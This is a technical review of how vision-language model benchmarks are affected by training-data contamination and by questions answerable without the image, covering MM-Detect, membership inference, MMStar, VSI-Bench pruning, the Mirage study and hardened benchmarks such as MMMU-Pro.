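Methods from text-only research did worst. One compares the probability that a model assigns to the original text with the probabilities it assigns to shuffled versions, and a small p-value suggests that the model has seen the original. For LLaVA on RealWorldQA, the p-value was about 0.93 both before and after contamination. For the clean Qwen2-VL-7B on MMStar, it was 0.006, which is either a false alarm or a sign that the "clean" model had already seen MMStar. Another method asks the model to complete a test question from memory.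 Contamination should raise this score if the method works, but it lowered Qwen's from 13.8% to between 1% and 3%.

Song and colleagues partly explain why contamination is hard to detect. Some text-based methods hide a word and ask the model to supply it, which is much easier when the picture shows the answer. Instruction tuning also makes models confident about most text, so a memorised sentence stands out less.

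### What MM-Detect found in twelve released models

Song and colleagues' MM-Detect framework has separate tests for multiple-choice questions and captions. The multiple-choice test shuffles the options so that the correct one always changes position, then measures any drop in accuracy.

The caption test is called slot guessing. A program translates a caption such as "a man rides a bike through the woods" into Chinese and back, which changes the wording but keeps most of the meaning. It then hides one noun, verb or adjective in each version, gives the model the image and asks it to fill in the missing word. A model that succeeds with the original caption but fails with the reworded one may have memorised the original.

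Both tests use the same two measures:

Δ = accuracy after the change − accuracy before it

Φ = (items right before and wrong after) / (all items).

A negative Δ suggests that the benchmark leaked, and a high Φ is meant to reveal individual leaked items even when the total hardly changes.

The deliberate leaks produced negative Δ values, averaging −2.9 points on ScienceQA and −5.0 on NoCaps, a set of captioned photographs. But shuffling the answer options removed only about a third of the ScienceQA inflation. The contaminated models scored nine points too high with the original order and still 5.9 too high with the new one. As with CircularEval, a model that has memorized the content of the right answer can pick it in any position, so a small Δ can accompany a much larger inflation.

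Song and colleagues then tested nine open and three commercial models and concluded that contamination was widespread, and worse in commercial models and on older benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the largest drops on multiple choice, 5.3 points on the ScienceQA training questions and 2.4 on the test questions. On COCO captions, GPT-4o dropped by 3.7 points. Rewording the instructions changed the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro by no more than 0.1 points.

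Most of the other drops are hard to distinguish from sampling error. Song and colleagues call a Δ between −0.2 and −1.6 "minor leakage", but 0.2 points is only about three of the 1,340 ScienceQA test questions. When they shuffled the options, the released LLaVA-1.5-7B went from right to wrong on about 141 questions and from wrong to right on about 158, so the standard error of its Δ is √(141 + 158)/1,340, or 1.3 points. Their own retrained copy of this model had a Δ of 0.1 and the released one had a Δ of 1.3, although neither had trained on the leaked questions.

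Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 5.3-point drop is more than four standard errors, so chance doesn't explain it, but a preference for certain answer positions could. If a model tends to choose option A when unsure, moving the correct answers around will change its score even if it has never seen the test. Scores can also rise. Yi-VL-6B gained 5.2 points on MMStar after shuffling, more than three standard errors, which contamination doesn't explain. Shuffling the options several more times would help distinguish memory of the published order from a general sensitivity to order.

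Claude 3.5 Sonnet also scored only 67.3% on the ScienceQA test questions, while the much smaller InternVL2-8B scored 92.3%. InternVL2's developers list ScienceQA among the model's fine-tuning data, so it is a useful check on the detector. MM-Detect found little sign of contamination in InternVL2, with a Δ of −0.3 on the training questions and +0.8 on the test questions, but gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet its most severe rating despite that model's modest score.

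The caption results are also inconsistent. The two largest drops on any caption set were on Vintage, 5.7 points for Phi-3-vision and 5.3 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Song and colleagues had included Vintage, a recent set of captioned artworks, as a contrast to older benchmarks that had had more time to leak. In their deliberate contamination experiment, LLaVA had a Δ of −3.2 on COCO when its training data included COCO captions and −0.6 when it didn't. The released LLaVA-1.5-7B, which should have learned from the same captions, also had a Δ of −0.6. The program randomly chooses which word to hide in each version of a caption, so some of these differences may arise because some words are easier to guess than others.

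Φ has a different weakness, because guessing raises it. A model that guesses on every four-option question has a ¼ × ¾, or 18.75%, chance of getting each one right before the shuffle and wrong after it. On MMStar, fuyu-8b scored 28.2%, barely above chance, and had the highest Φ of the twelve models, 17.7%. InternVL2-8B had the best accuracy and the lowest Φ, 5.1%. Φ seems to reflect how often a model guesses more than how many items leaked.

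The thresholds also come from a single small model. Song and colleagues call a multiple-choice leak severe when Δ is −2.9 or lower, which is the average for their three deliberately contaminated 7B models. One of the three had a Δ of only −2.1 and would count as a partial leak, even though its training data contained the same 1,340 test questions as the others. Nobody has shown that these thresholds apply to a much larger commercial model with different training.

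Song and colleagues tested whether leaks began in text-only training by giving MMStar questions without images to the six language models underlying seven of the VLMs. The models were told to say when they didn't know, and their accuracy ranged from 3.4% to 25.6%. The researchers suggest that higher-scoring language models belong to VLMs with a higher Φ, but the correlation across the seven VLMs is about 0.6, which isn't statistically significant with so few models.

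### Can a model reveal which images it has seen?

Membership inference is meant to detect whether a particular example was in the training data. The examiner gives the model an image, asks for a description and records the probability the model assigns to each word. One score averages these probabilities. Another, Min-K%, uses only the least likely words, on the theory that even these should get higher probabilities if the model was trained on the example.

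Researchers rate such methods by AUROC, the chance that a method scores a randomly chosen training image higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1. *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduced VL-MIA, a test set for VLMs, and reported AUROCs of up to 0.82. Its unseen images were recent Flickr photographs or pictures from the image generator DALL-E, whereas the training images were older photographs.

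That difference was enough to tell the two groups apart. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*, trained a small image classifier on 300 of the Flickr-based images, and it separated the rest with an AUROC of 0.99 without using any VLM. They also built sets in which the models had seen either all of the images or none, and the methods still reported a difference. The methods' apparent success came from the age and style of the pictures.

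With properly matched images, the methods do little better than chance. Zhu and colleagues took both the seen and unseen images from random splits of COCO, and no method scored above 0.6 on any of four open models. For *OpenLVLM-MIA*, Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a LLaVA-style model entirely on public data, so they knew exactly which images were in its training data. Ten methods scored between 0.41 and 0.53 on 6,000 images. When set to wrongly flag 5% of unseen images, the best method identified only 7.8% of the training images.

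Access to the model's internal activity hardly helped. Zhu and colleagues trained classifiers on it, and most stayed below 0.65. The researchers suspect that each image appears too rarely in a large model's training to leave a clear trace. Developers also often replace the original captions with better ones, so an examiner doesn't know which text the model was trained on.

It is easier to detect whether a model was trained on an image if you have the exact text that accompanied it in training. Outsiders often have that text for benchmarks, because the questions are public and often the answers are too. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-7B on images from ChartQA and DocVQA, detection with the exact text reached an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.79 after three training passes. Without the text, it reached only 0.61 to 0.65 after ten.

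Combining many items also helps. If a method has an AUROC of 0.55 on single images and its scores are roughly bell-shaped, averaging over 100 independent images would raise it to about 0.9. Zhu and colleagues saw large improvements, but they repeatedly drew their sets from the same 300 training and 300 unseen images. Averaging would also amplify any chance difference between those two groups, and that alone could produce an AUROC of around 0.7, so their figures may be too optimistic.

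Auditing a benchmark with this method would require a second group of items that closely match the benchmark's and that the model has certainly not seen. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models* (2025), which also tests whole sets of images, assumes such a match and leaves the effect of a mismatch to future work. Designers who withheld a random part of their items could supply the second group, but nobody can create one for a benchmark that is already fully public.

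### Detection in current commercial models

The commercial models in these experiments are old. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Park and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Neither study covers Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5, which led Vals AI's MMMU-Pro leaderboard in September 2026.

The older models' results don't show that they hadn't seen the benchmark. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored three to four points higher on RealWorldQA's altered images than on the originals, but Park and colleagues assumed from the start that neither model had seen the benchmark, and used the result to support their method. The original and altered scores may also cover different sets of questions, because Gemini's original score of 68.37% is possible with all 765 questions but not with the 440 that have altered versions.

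Later training can also make contamination harder to detect. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that when text-only reasoning models went through reinforcement learning after a leak, the signals most detectors use weakened but much of the score inflation remained. Many current VLMs also go through reinforcement learning, but nobody has repeated the experiment with images.

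A contamination test based on changed items may also miss a leak if the model is strong enough to solve the changed versions, as Song and colleagues acknowledge. A model could have memorised the whole benchmark and still read a new speed-limit sign correctly. Its score on the changed items would still be good evidence of what it can do.

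## How much of a score can a model earn without the image?

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that three leading commercial models of 2025 answered 45% to 50% of the questions in MMMU-Pro correctly without the images. Guessing among the four options would give 25%, and the same models scored 68% to 81% with the images. Models also do well above chance without images on several other vision-language benchmarks. A model can therefore answer many items from the question text and what it knows or remembers. This doesn't mean that it ignores the image when it has one.

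### Language priors in early visual question answering

A language prior is a tendency to give the answer that usually goes with a question's wording. Most bananas in photographs are yellow, so a model can answer a question about a banana's colour without looking at the image. Brown and colleagues recount that soon after the first VQA benchmark appeared, researchers noticed models getting high scores this way. One response was VQA-CP, a 2018 benchmark in which the usual answers differ between the training and test splits. If "two" is the most common answer to "how many" questions in training but not in the test, a model that has only learned to say "two" will do badly. Other researchers changed the training instead. A method called RUBi gives less weight to examples that a model given only the question already answers confidently.

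These remedies target patterns a model learns from a benchmark's own training split. A modern VLM also has the general knowledge of its language model, which rearranging the splits does not remove.

### Correcting blind accuracy for luck

Blind accuracy, a model's accuracy when the image is withheld, includes lucky guesses. Let b be the blind accuracy, m the number of options and k the share of items that the model answers from the text. If it guesses the rest, then

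k = (b − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m).

A blind score of 51.2% with four options gives k = 0.262/0.75, or about 35%. The other 16 points come from lucky guesses. *MuseBench* (2026), a test about audiovisual art, applies the same correction item by item because its questions have different numbers of options.

The formula treats every item as either known or a pure guess. A model that always rules out two of the four options and then guesses scores 50%, which gives it a k of 33%, although it doesn't know any answer for certain. Refusals lower k, and a model that declines to answer can score below chance and get a negative k.

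The score expected from guessing also depends on the marking rule. Under CircularEval, a model must choose the right option in every rotation of the m options, so a guesser succeeds with probability (1/m)^m, as *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026) explains for a set of Polish benchmarks. With four options that is 0.4%, so a blind score of 18% is far above chance, though it would be below the 25% expected from guessing under ordinary marking.

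### MMStar and its two measures

*Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), which introduced MMStar, reports scores on six benchmarks for 22 text-only language models and for 16 VLMs tested with and without the images. The table gives the results for GPT-4V. The last column shows its score without images, corrected for chance using the study's random-choice score.

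| Benchmark | Random choice | Image withheld | Image shown | Answered from text (k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceQA | 24.2% | 68.2% | 81.4% | 58% |
| AI2D | 23.8% | 62.5% | 75.3% | 51% |
| MMMU | 22.1% | 45.1% | 53.6% | 30% |
| MMBench | 0.0% | 17.6% | 69.6% | 18% |
| MathVista | 17.9% | 25.4% | 44.7% | 9% |
| SEED-Bench | 24.3% | 28.4% | 71.6% | 5% |

The share of questions a model can answer without the image varies widely between benchmarks. GPT-4V could answer about half of AI2D's questions about science diagrams without the diagram, but almost none of SEED-Bench's questions about photographs. At least six of eight large language models answered correctly from the text alone on 57.2% of ScienceQA questions and 46.2% of AI2D questions. Luck explains little of this, because eight independent guessers would produce at least six correct answers on only about 0.4% of four-option questions.

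MMStar's designers proposed two measures. If S_v is a VLM's score with images, S_wv its score without them, and S_t the score of the language model it was built on, then

multi-modal gain = S_v − S_wv

multi-modal leakage = max(0, S_wv − S_t).

The gain is the number of points the images add. Averaged over the 16 VLMs, it ranged from 5.8 points on MMMU to 50.1 on MMBench. This may be because MMBench's questions depend more on the image, which is a simpler explanation than the designers' suggestion that the models' training data overlapped more with MMBench's subject matter. A low gain can also mean that the models were too weak to use the images. GPT-4V gained 8.5 points on MMMU, whereas the models that Asadi and colleagues tested on MMMU-Pro two years later gained 18 to 36.

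Leakage, the amount by which a VLM without images outscores its own language model, is weak evidence that the image-text training data contained test items. The VLM must have learned something in multi-modal training that helps with the text of the questions, but that may be the answer format, or giving an answer at all, rather than the test items. On MMMU without images, the VLM Sphinx-X-MoE scored 43.6% and its language model, Mixtral, scored 25.7%, which gives a leakage of 17.9 points. Mixtral scored 35.1% when it was first shown two worked examples, which would reduce the leakage to 8.5 points. Another language model, Qwen1.5-72B, went from 21.4% to 42.4% on MMMU with two examples.

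MMStar's designers kept an item only if no more than two of eight large language models answered it correctly from the text alone. This cut 22,401 items to 11,607, a reduction of 48%. If all eight models had guessed at random, the filter would still have removed about a third of the items. Three experts then selected 1,500 items that need the image and vary in difficulty. On these items, 22 language models scored between 7% and 26%, compared with 24.6% for random choice. The eight models used for filtering were almost certain to score low, but the other 14 did no better. GPT-4V scored 57.1% with high-resolution images.

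### Training a text-only model on the test

A blind test only finds the items that a particular model can already answer. Brown and colleagues wanted to know how much a model could learn from the wording and answers of the test itself, and designed a "Test-set Stress-Test":

1. Divide the test items into five parts.
2. Fine-tune a text-only model on the questions, options and answers of four parts.
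3. Let it answer the fifth part, and record the probability it gives to each correct answer.
4. Repeat this until every part has had its turn as the fifth.

The recorded probability is the item's bias score, s(x). Since the fine-tuning never includes the item, a high score must come from general knowledge, patterns shared with other items, or something the language model had already memorised. With Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, the whole procedure takes about 20 minutes on four GPUs.

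| Benchmark | Blind accuracy before | After five-fold training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoMME | 35.3% | 41.7% | 6.4 |
| MMMU (validation) | 34.9% | 43.5% | 8.6 |
| VSI-Bench | 25.0% | 56.4% | 31.4 |
| CV-Bench | 40.1% | 73.4% | 33.3 |

The two benchmarks with the largest gains use question templates, which make patterns easy to learn. VSI-Bench tests spatial reasoning about videos of rooms. The answer to more than half of its counting questions is three or less, so "two" is a good guess. Other questions ask for the order in which objects appear, and the clock comes fourth in all 50 correct answers that include one.

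Brown and colleagues also built a version that uses a random forest, an older type of classifier that combines many decision trees. It needs hand-made features, such as how often an object is the right answer, but it runs in minutes on an ordinary processor and shows which features matter. For VSI-Bench's questions about object size, nearly all the predictive power came from the average size of that kind of object in the other items. Dishwashers in the dataset average 90 centimetres with a standard deviation of only 3, so a model can estimate a dishwasher's size without the video.

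The smaller gain on MMMU doesn't mean its questions need the image. The language model already scored well above chance before training on them, probably because it knew some of the college material. Within one family of VLMs, Brown and colleagues found that using a larger language model raised MMMU scores more than adding the images did, while adding the images helped more on VSI-Bench.

### Pruning VSI-Bench

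Brown and colleagues remove the questions with the highest bias scores in small batches. They recalculate all the scores after each batch because removing some questions changes the patterns among the rest. If they deleted many questions with the answer "two", for example, "three" might become the best guess. They stop when they have reached a fixed limit on removals or when no remaining score exceeds a threshold. For VSI-Bench, they used the random-forest scores and removed 937 of 3,056 questions, including 37% of the counting questions. They call the remaining 2,119 VSI-Bench-Debiased.

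LLaVA-Video-7B was fine-tuned on 10,000 new questions to test whether a VLM would exploit such patterns. The questions used VSI-Bench's templates but came from the training splits of the underlying video collections.

| Test | Condition | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | With video | 36.7% | 57.1% | 20.4 |
| VSI-Bench | Without video | 25.9% | 44.7% | 18.8 |
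| VSI-Bench-Debiased | With video | 31.3% | 48.7% | 17.4 |
| VSI-Bench-Debiased | Without video | 20.3% | 32.0% | 11.7 |

On the original test, training raised the model's score almost as much without the video (18.8 points) as with it (20.4 points). A developer who saw only the 20.4-point rise could easily conclude that the model had become much better at spatial reasoning. Without the video, the untrained model scored 25.9%, less than the 34.0% that always giving the most frequent answer would earn, so about eight of the 18.8 points only brought it up to that level.

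The gains with and without the video are close in size, but they may not come from the same items. A model could also learn to use the video on some items where the blind model learned to guess. Even so, the results make it unlikely that much of the improvement came from using the video. Pruning helped only partly, since the blind model still made two thirds of the gain on VSI-Bench-Debiased, compared with 92% on the original.

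*Hidden Sensitivity in Spatial Reasoning Evaluation* supports the diagnosis with a different method. It measured how strongly VSI-Bench scores depend on features the test isn't meant to measure, and found that the correct answer's value and the type of object directly affected the scores of several VLMs. Reweighting the items to cancel these effects changed the models' ranking considerably.

### Mirage: answering about images that aren't there

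Asadi and colleagues call an answer a "mirage" if it describes a non-existent image without any sign of doubt. They sent commercial models 200 questions about images with no image attached. Asked "What is the license plate number shown?", Gemini 3 Pro replied that the plate was BYR 3342, from Texas. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. Adding an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, as evaluators commonly do, raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most models. In *Detect Before You Leap*, Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026) report rates of 57.3% to 75.0% for 14 VLMs in a larger test that also included unrelated images.

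These rates count unsupported answers, whether right or wrong. For benchmarks, Asadi and colleagues define a separate "mirage score":

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images.

GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were tested on six benchmarks, three of them medical and two made of videos. Without the images, the models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy. The share ranged from 60% to 99% on individual benchmarks, with the medical ones at the upper end.

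However, the mirage score also counts lucky guesses. One of the medical benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes/no questions in this experiment. A model that gets 75% with the X-rays and 50% by guessing at random without them has a mirage score of 67%, even though it learned nothing from the text. Subtracting the chance level from both accuracies gives a fairer ratio. The table does this for the nine cases in which Asadi and colleagues publish exact counts, assuming four options on MMMU-Pro and five on the two medical benchmarks.

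| Benchmark | Model | Without images | With images | Mirage score | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 63% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 73% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 55% | 35% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9% | 65.5% | 67% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2% | 65.9% | 75% | 64% |
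| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9% | 77.8% | 49% | 31% |
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8% | 61.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9% | 63.5% | 71% | 57% |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1% | 68.8% | 47% | 25% |

The correction lowers the average ratio from 63% to 47%. That is still high for tests of vision, especially since MMMU-Pro had already filtered out questions that text-only models could answer.

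On MicroVQA, a test about microscope pictures, Gemini 3 Pro scored 32.1% without images and gained 36.7 points with them. On MedXpertQA-MM, the images also added more than the model scored without them. Both results come from Asadi and colleagues, and they contradict the same paper's claim that accuracy without images was greater than the accuracy the images added in every case.

Gemini 3 Pro had the highest score with images on all three benchmarks and the lowest without them. On MMMU-Pro, it scored 13 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro with images and five points lower without them, so better guessing from the text can't explain its improvement. The drop may only mean that the newer model declines to answer more often when there is no image.

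### A text-only model that beat radiologists

In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only model on ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. They used 100,000 of the public training questions, without the X-rays. The model, a three-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, was released about nine months before the benchmark. On the private test questions, it beat every VLM it was compared with, including far larger commercial ones, and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%.

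The test questions were private and the language model was older than the benchmark, so the model probably had not memorised the answers. It must have learned regularities in how the questions, options and answers go together. A high ReXVQA score is therefore poor evidence that a model can read X-rays.

The comparison with radiologists is less meaningful, because they hadn't practised on 100,000 questions from the same source, and a person who reads the X-ray has no reason to study which option the question writers tend to favour. The result also doesn't show that the commercial VLMs used these regularities. They scored lower than the text-only model, which suggests that they had learned them less well.

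### Guessing and assuming that there is an image

The wording of a blind test affects its result. Asadi and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 without images on three benchmarks, with two different prompts. "Mirage mode" used the usual prompt without the image. "Guess mode" also told the model that the image had been removed and that it should take its best guess and give a reason. Accuracy was lower in guess mode on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, mirage mode did better in 23 of the 30 subjects, guess mode in five, and two were tied.

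The researchers infer that the model works in two ways, and that answering as if it could see an image lets it use patterns that deliberate guessing doesn't. That is possible, but they tested only one model this way, and the added request for a reason may also have affected the answers. Benchmark designers often use a guessing prompt to find items that don't need the image, and either way they will miss some.

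The usual benchmark prompt also included the instruction that models "MUST select exactly one answer". A model that picks an option without the image is following that instruction, so its benchmark answers are weaker evidence that it is responding as if it had seen an image than its replies about the missing licence plate.

### B-Clean and the items that remain

Asadi and colleagues propose a filter called B-Clean. They test every model without images and remove each item that at least one model gets right. They then compare the models with images on the remaining items. With GPT-5.1 and the two Gemini models, this left 428 of 1,730 items in MMMU-Pro, 514 of 2,000 in MedXpertQA-MM and 240 of 1,042 in MicroVQA.

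Removing about three quarters of a benchmark sounds like proof that most of it was faulty, but the filter also removes lucky guesses. Three models guessing independently among four options would between them hit the right answer on

1 − (3/4)³ ≈ 58%

of the items, and with five options on 49%. More than half of a perfect four-option test would thus disappear. Asadi and colleagues themselves say that a high removal rate doesn't necessarily reflect poor quality, and that the cleaned scores are only good for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning.

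Testing a model several times without the images can help distinguish lucky guesses from knowledge. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, GPT-6 Astra tried all 522 tasks three times without the images or videos. It passed 67 tasks at least once, but only four all three times. It scored 6.6% without the images or videos and 53.6% with them.

| Cleaned benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
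|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 67.1% | 68.2% | 72.8% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 41.1% | 39.1% | 52.3% |
| MicroVQA | 15.4% | 22.1% | 23.2% |

The MMMU-Pro scores in this table are good evidence that the models use images. With the images, all three correctly answered at least two thirds of the questions that none of them had got right from the text alone. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored as well on these questions as on the full benchmark.

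On MicroVQA the scores are close to the 20% expected from guessing, and GPT-5.1's is below it. The filter partly explains this. It keeps questions whose wording leads models to a wrong answer, and a model that still leans towards that answer when it sees the image will do worse than random guessing. Questions with wrong answer keys also pass the filter more often than those with correct keys. If 50 of MicroVQA's 1,042 keys were wrong and 40 of those questions passed, they would make up a sixth of the cleaned set. Models may also be bad at reading microscope images, but the filtered test can't show how bad.

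Asadi and colleagues report that the ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks. On both, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place, and the new gaps between them are about five and ten questions, well within sampling error. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first throughout.

### Knowledge, patterns or memory?

Knowledge of the subject, patterns in the test's answers and memory of the items can all raise a model's accuracy without the image, but they differ in how much they help on new questions.

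Knowledge of a subject can help a model answer any question on it without the image. The MMStar paper describes an item that pairs a map with the question "What is the capital of Nebraska?", which can be answered without the map. It suggests asking for the capital of the highlighted area instead, so that the model has to identify the state first. Learned answer patterns help only on questions made in the same way. A model that has learned to say "two" on VSI-Bench would gain nothing from this habit when counting the chairs in a room with many of them. Memorizing an item helps only with that item or a close copy of it.

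The evidence for memory is the weakest of the three. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* reports that 16 of 22 language models correctly answered a question that seems to need its image. The paper treats this as a sign of leaked data, although models often make the same guess. Asadi and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro's blind accuracy on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM rose when the prompt named the benchmark. The name might help the model recall the items, or only the usual style of their answers. A clearer test would use new questions on the same subjects. If blind accuracy stayed the same, knowledge would be the likely cause.

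### Removing the image a little at a time

In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) weakened images gradually instead of removing them at once, randomly dropping up to 75% of the image tokens before they reached the language model. Their main test was POPE, a set of yes/no questions about objects. Accuracy fell by only about 3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and a small Qwen3 model. Two larger models did slightly better with a quarter of the tokens missing than with all of them present.

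When Lan and colleagues removed the image completely, accuracy on POPE fell to chance or close to it, which suggests that the models do use the image on this benchmark.

| Model | Full image | Half blacked out | Three quarters blacked out | No image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96% | 87% | 81% | 50% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 94% | 89% | 80% | 57% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94% | 87% | 76% | 50% |

Models therefore can't answer POPE's questions from the text alone, and the small effect of dropping image tokens must have another cause. The image encoder mixes information between patches, so the remaining tokens can still contain information from the deleted ones, as Lan and colleagues acknowledge. A large object also covers many patches, and a few are often enough to recognise it. Blacking out parts of the photograph removes the information before the encoder can spread it, and lowers scores more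 than dropping tokens does.

The researchers then blacked out only the object the question asked about. Across seven models, the share of "yes" answers fell from 93–99% to 67–94%. A black patch in the shape of a dog still looks like a dog, so this doesn't fully remove the object. When they blacked out a rectangle around the object, the range was 44–84%. In another experiment, they replaced the object with an unrelated one, so the correct answer was always "no". Six models still answered "yes" in 27–63% of cases.

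These errors point to a shortcut that a blind test can't detect. A model given a picture of a baseball field may answer that there is a glove in it because there usually is one, without detecting one in the picture. The model needs the image to recognize the field, so its blind accuracy is at chance and the item passes every filter based on text-only models.

### Does a model that can answer blind ignore the image?

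If a model can answer an item from its text alone, the benchmark has a weakness, but that is little evidence of how the model answers when it also has the image. A doctor who could guess a diagnosis from the patient's history may still look carefully at the scan. Asadi and colleagues accept this and say they don't claim that models never use images.

A model that scores s with images and b without them needed the image for at least s − b of the items. For Gemini 3 Pro on MMMU-Pro, that minimum is 36% of the test. If a model answers an item correctly both with and without the image, only changing the image can show whether the model used it. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash did well on Park and colleagues' altered photographs, so they were using the images at least on that test.

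Published responses to *Mirage* have mostly built on it. Gary Marcus, in *The mirage of visual understanding in current frontier models*, called the paper "damning". Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, suggest that it describes two different things. In one, the model answers from the text and disregards the visual input. In the other, it forms an internal representation of an image that isn't there. To measure how much the text helps, they compare the probability of the correct answer a* given the question Q with its probability given only "What is the answer?":

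log p(a* | Q) − log p(a* | "What is the answer?").

For one small VLM the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so the question typically made the right answer about three times as likely. On VQA-RAD it was −0.41, so the question made the right answer less likely. Blind answers to VQA-RAD's questions are therefore harder to explain by clues in the text. Ben-Levi and colleagues present the distinction as a hypothesis and their evidence as correlational. They also label an answer mirage-like if the model gives much the same reply with and without the image. But the replies can also match when the model has used the image properly and its blind guess was right.

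Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, explain why ordinary training does little to prevent blind answers. Training rewards a model for giving the correct answer A a high probability. With the question Q and the image V, the lowest average loss it can reach is H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty that remains about the answer. A model that ignores the image can reach H(A | Q). The difference,

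H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q),

is the information that the image adds to the question. If the question nearly determines the answer, the difference is close to zero and training barely penalises a model for not looking. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so a model never learns to decline.

Ahmed and colleagues tested ten kinds of images, from X-rays to video frames, and found that seeing the image added between 1.2 and 77.3 points of accuracy, depending on the kind. They then trained models on questions paired with the right image, a blank one or one of two kinds of wrong image, with refusal as the correct response to all but the right image. The share of unsupported answers to blank and wrong images fell from 45–88% to 3–18%, but some models also refused valid images, in one case a quarter of them.

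Training the model to refuse to answer without the image reduced unsupported answers on MMStar, which was not part of the training, from 38.0% to 5.2%, while accuracy with the correct image stayed within one point. If the model had earned its score by ignoring the images, this training should have lowered its accuracy far more. But MMStar contains few questions that a model can answer from the text, so the result may not hold for benchmarks such as AI2D, where many more can be answered that way.

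## Can an old benchmark be repaired by filtering and hardening it?

Designers have tried to repair flawed or saturated benchmarks by pairing each question with a second image, deleting weak items, adding answer options and collecting harder material. Scores fell by 6 to 39 points when the repaired tests were released. On MMMU-Pro and CharXiv, two of the best documented, models regained the lost points within two years. Part of each drop came from fewer lucky guesses or the deletion of easy items, which have little to do with vision.

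### VQA v2 gives each question two photographs

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) measured how far the first VQA benchmark rewarded language priors. "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of the questions beginning "What sport is", and "2" to 39% of those beginning "How many". Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" would have been right 87% of the time, because the people who wrote the questions could see the photograph and mostly asked about things in it.

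VQA v2, released in 2017, repaired the original VQA benchmark by adding a second photograph for which the same question had a different answer. For each question, a program found the 24 photographs most similar to the original. A paid worker picked one for which the question still made sense but the old answer was wrong, and ten other workers then answered the question for the new photograph. A model that sees only the question gives the same answer both times, so it can get at most one of the two right. Balancing the total number of "yes" and "no" answers would not have imposed this limit, because questions beginning "Is there a clock" would still almost always have had the answer "yes".

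For 22% of the questions, the workers found no suitable second photograph. A question about the color of a banana, for example, is hard to pair because few pictures show one that isn't yellow. In about 9% of cases, the ten new workers settled on the same answer as for the first photograph, so the pair didn't work as intended.

| Model | Trained and tested on the original | Trained on the original, tested on VQA v2 | Trained and tested on VQA v2 |
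|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 48.2% | 41.4% | 43.0% |
| MCB (winner of the 2016 VQA challenge) | 60.4% | 54.2% | 59.1% |

MCB lost 6.1 points on the new test and regained 4.9 of them after training on the new data. Much of that recovery came from almost twice as many training examples. With the original amount, MCB reached only 56.1%. Its lead over the question-only model, a rough measure of what the image adds, grew from 12 points to 16. The repair made the photographs matter more, although a model could still score 43% without them.

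### The three steps of MMMU-Pro

By September 2024, ten months after MMMU came out, the best score on it was 69.1%. Much of the original team then published a hardened version. Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MMMU-Pro*, changed the benchmark in three steps:

1. Four open text-only models answered every question ten times without the image. The team dropped a question if at least three of the models got it right more than five times, then sampled 1,800 of the remaining questions, 60 for each subject.
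2. The team raised the number of options from four to as many as ten. GPT-4o wrote the new wrong options, Claude 3.5 screened them, and people checked the result in two rounds. The reviewers also removed 70 questions with a weak connection to their image, which left 1,730.
3. Annotators displayed each question on a screen, with varying fonts and backgrounds, and took a photo or screenshot. In this version the model gets no text apart from what is in the picture.

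The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of a model's scores on the ten-option and picture-only versions. Models scored between 16.8 points (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 26.9 points (VILA-1.5-40B) lower on this measure than on MMMU's validation split.

| Model | MMMU (validation) | Filtered, four options | Ten options | Question inside the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.1% | 64.7% | 54.0% | 49.7% |
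| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3% | 63.7% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8% | 52.3% | 38.0% | 24.0% |
| VILA-1.5-40B | 51.9% | 46.8% | 35.9% | 14.1% |
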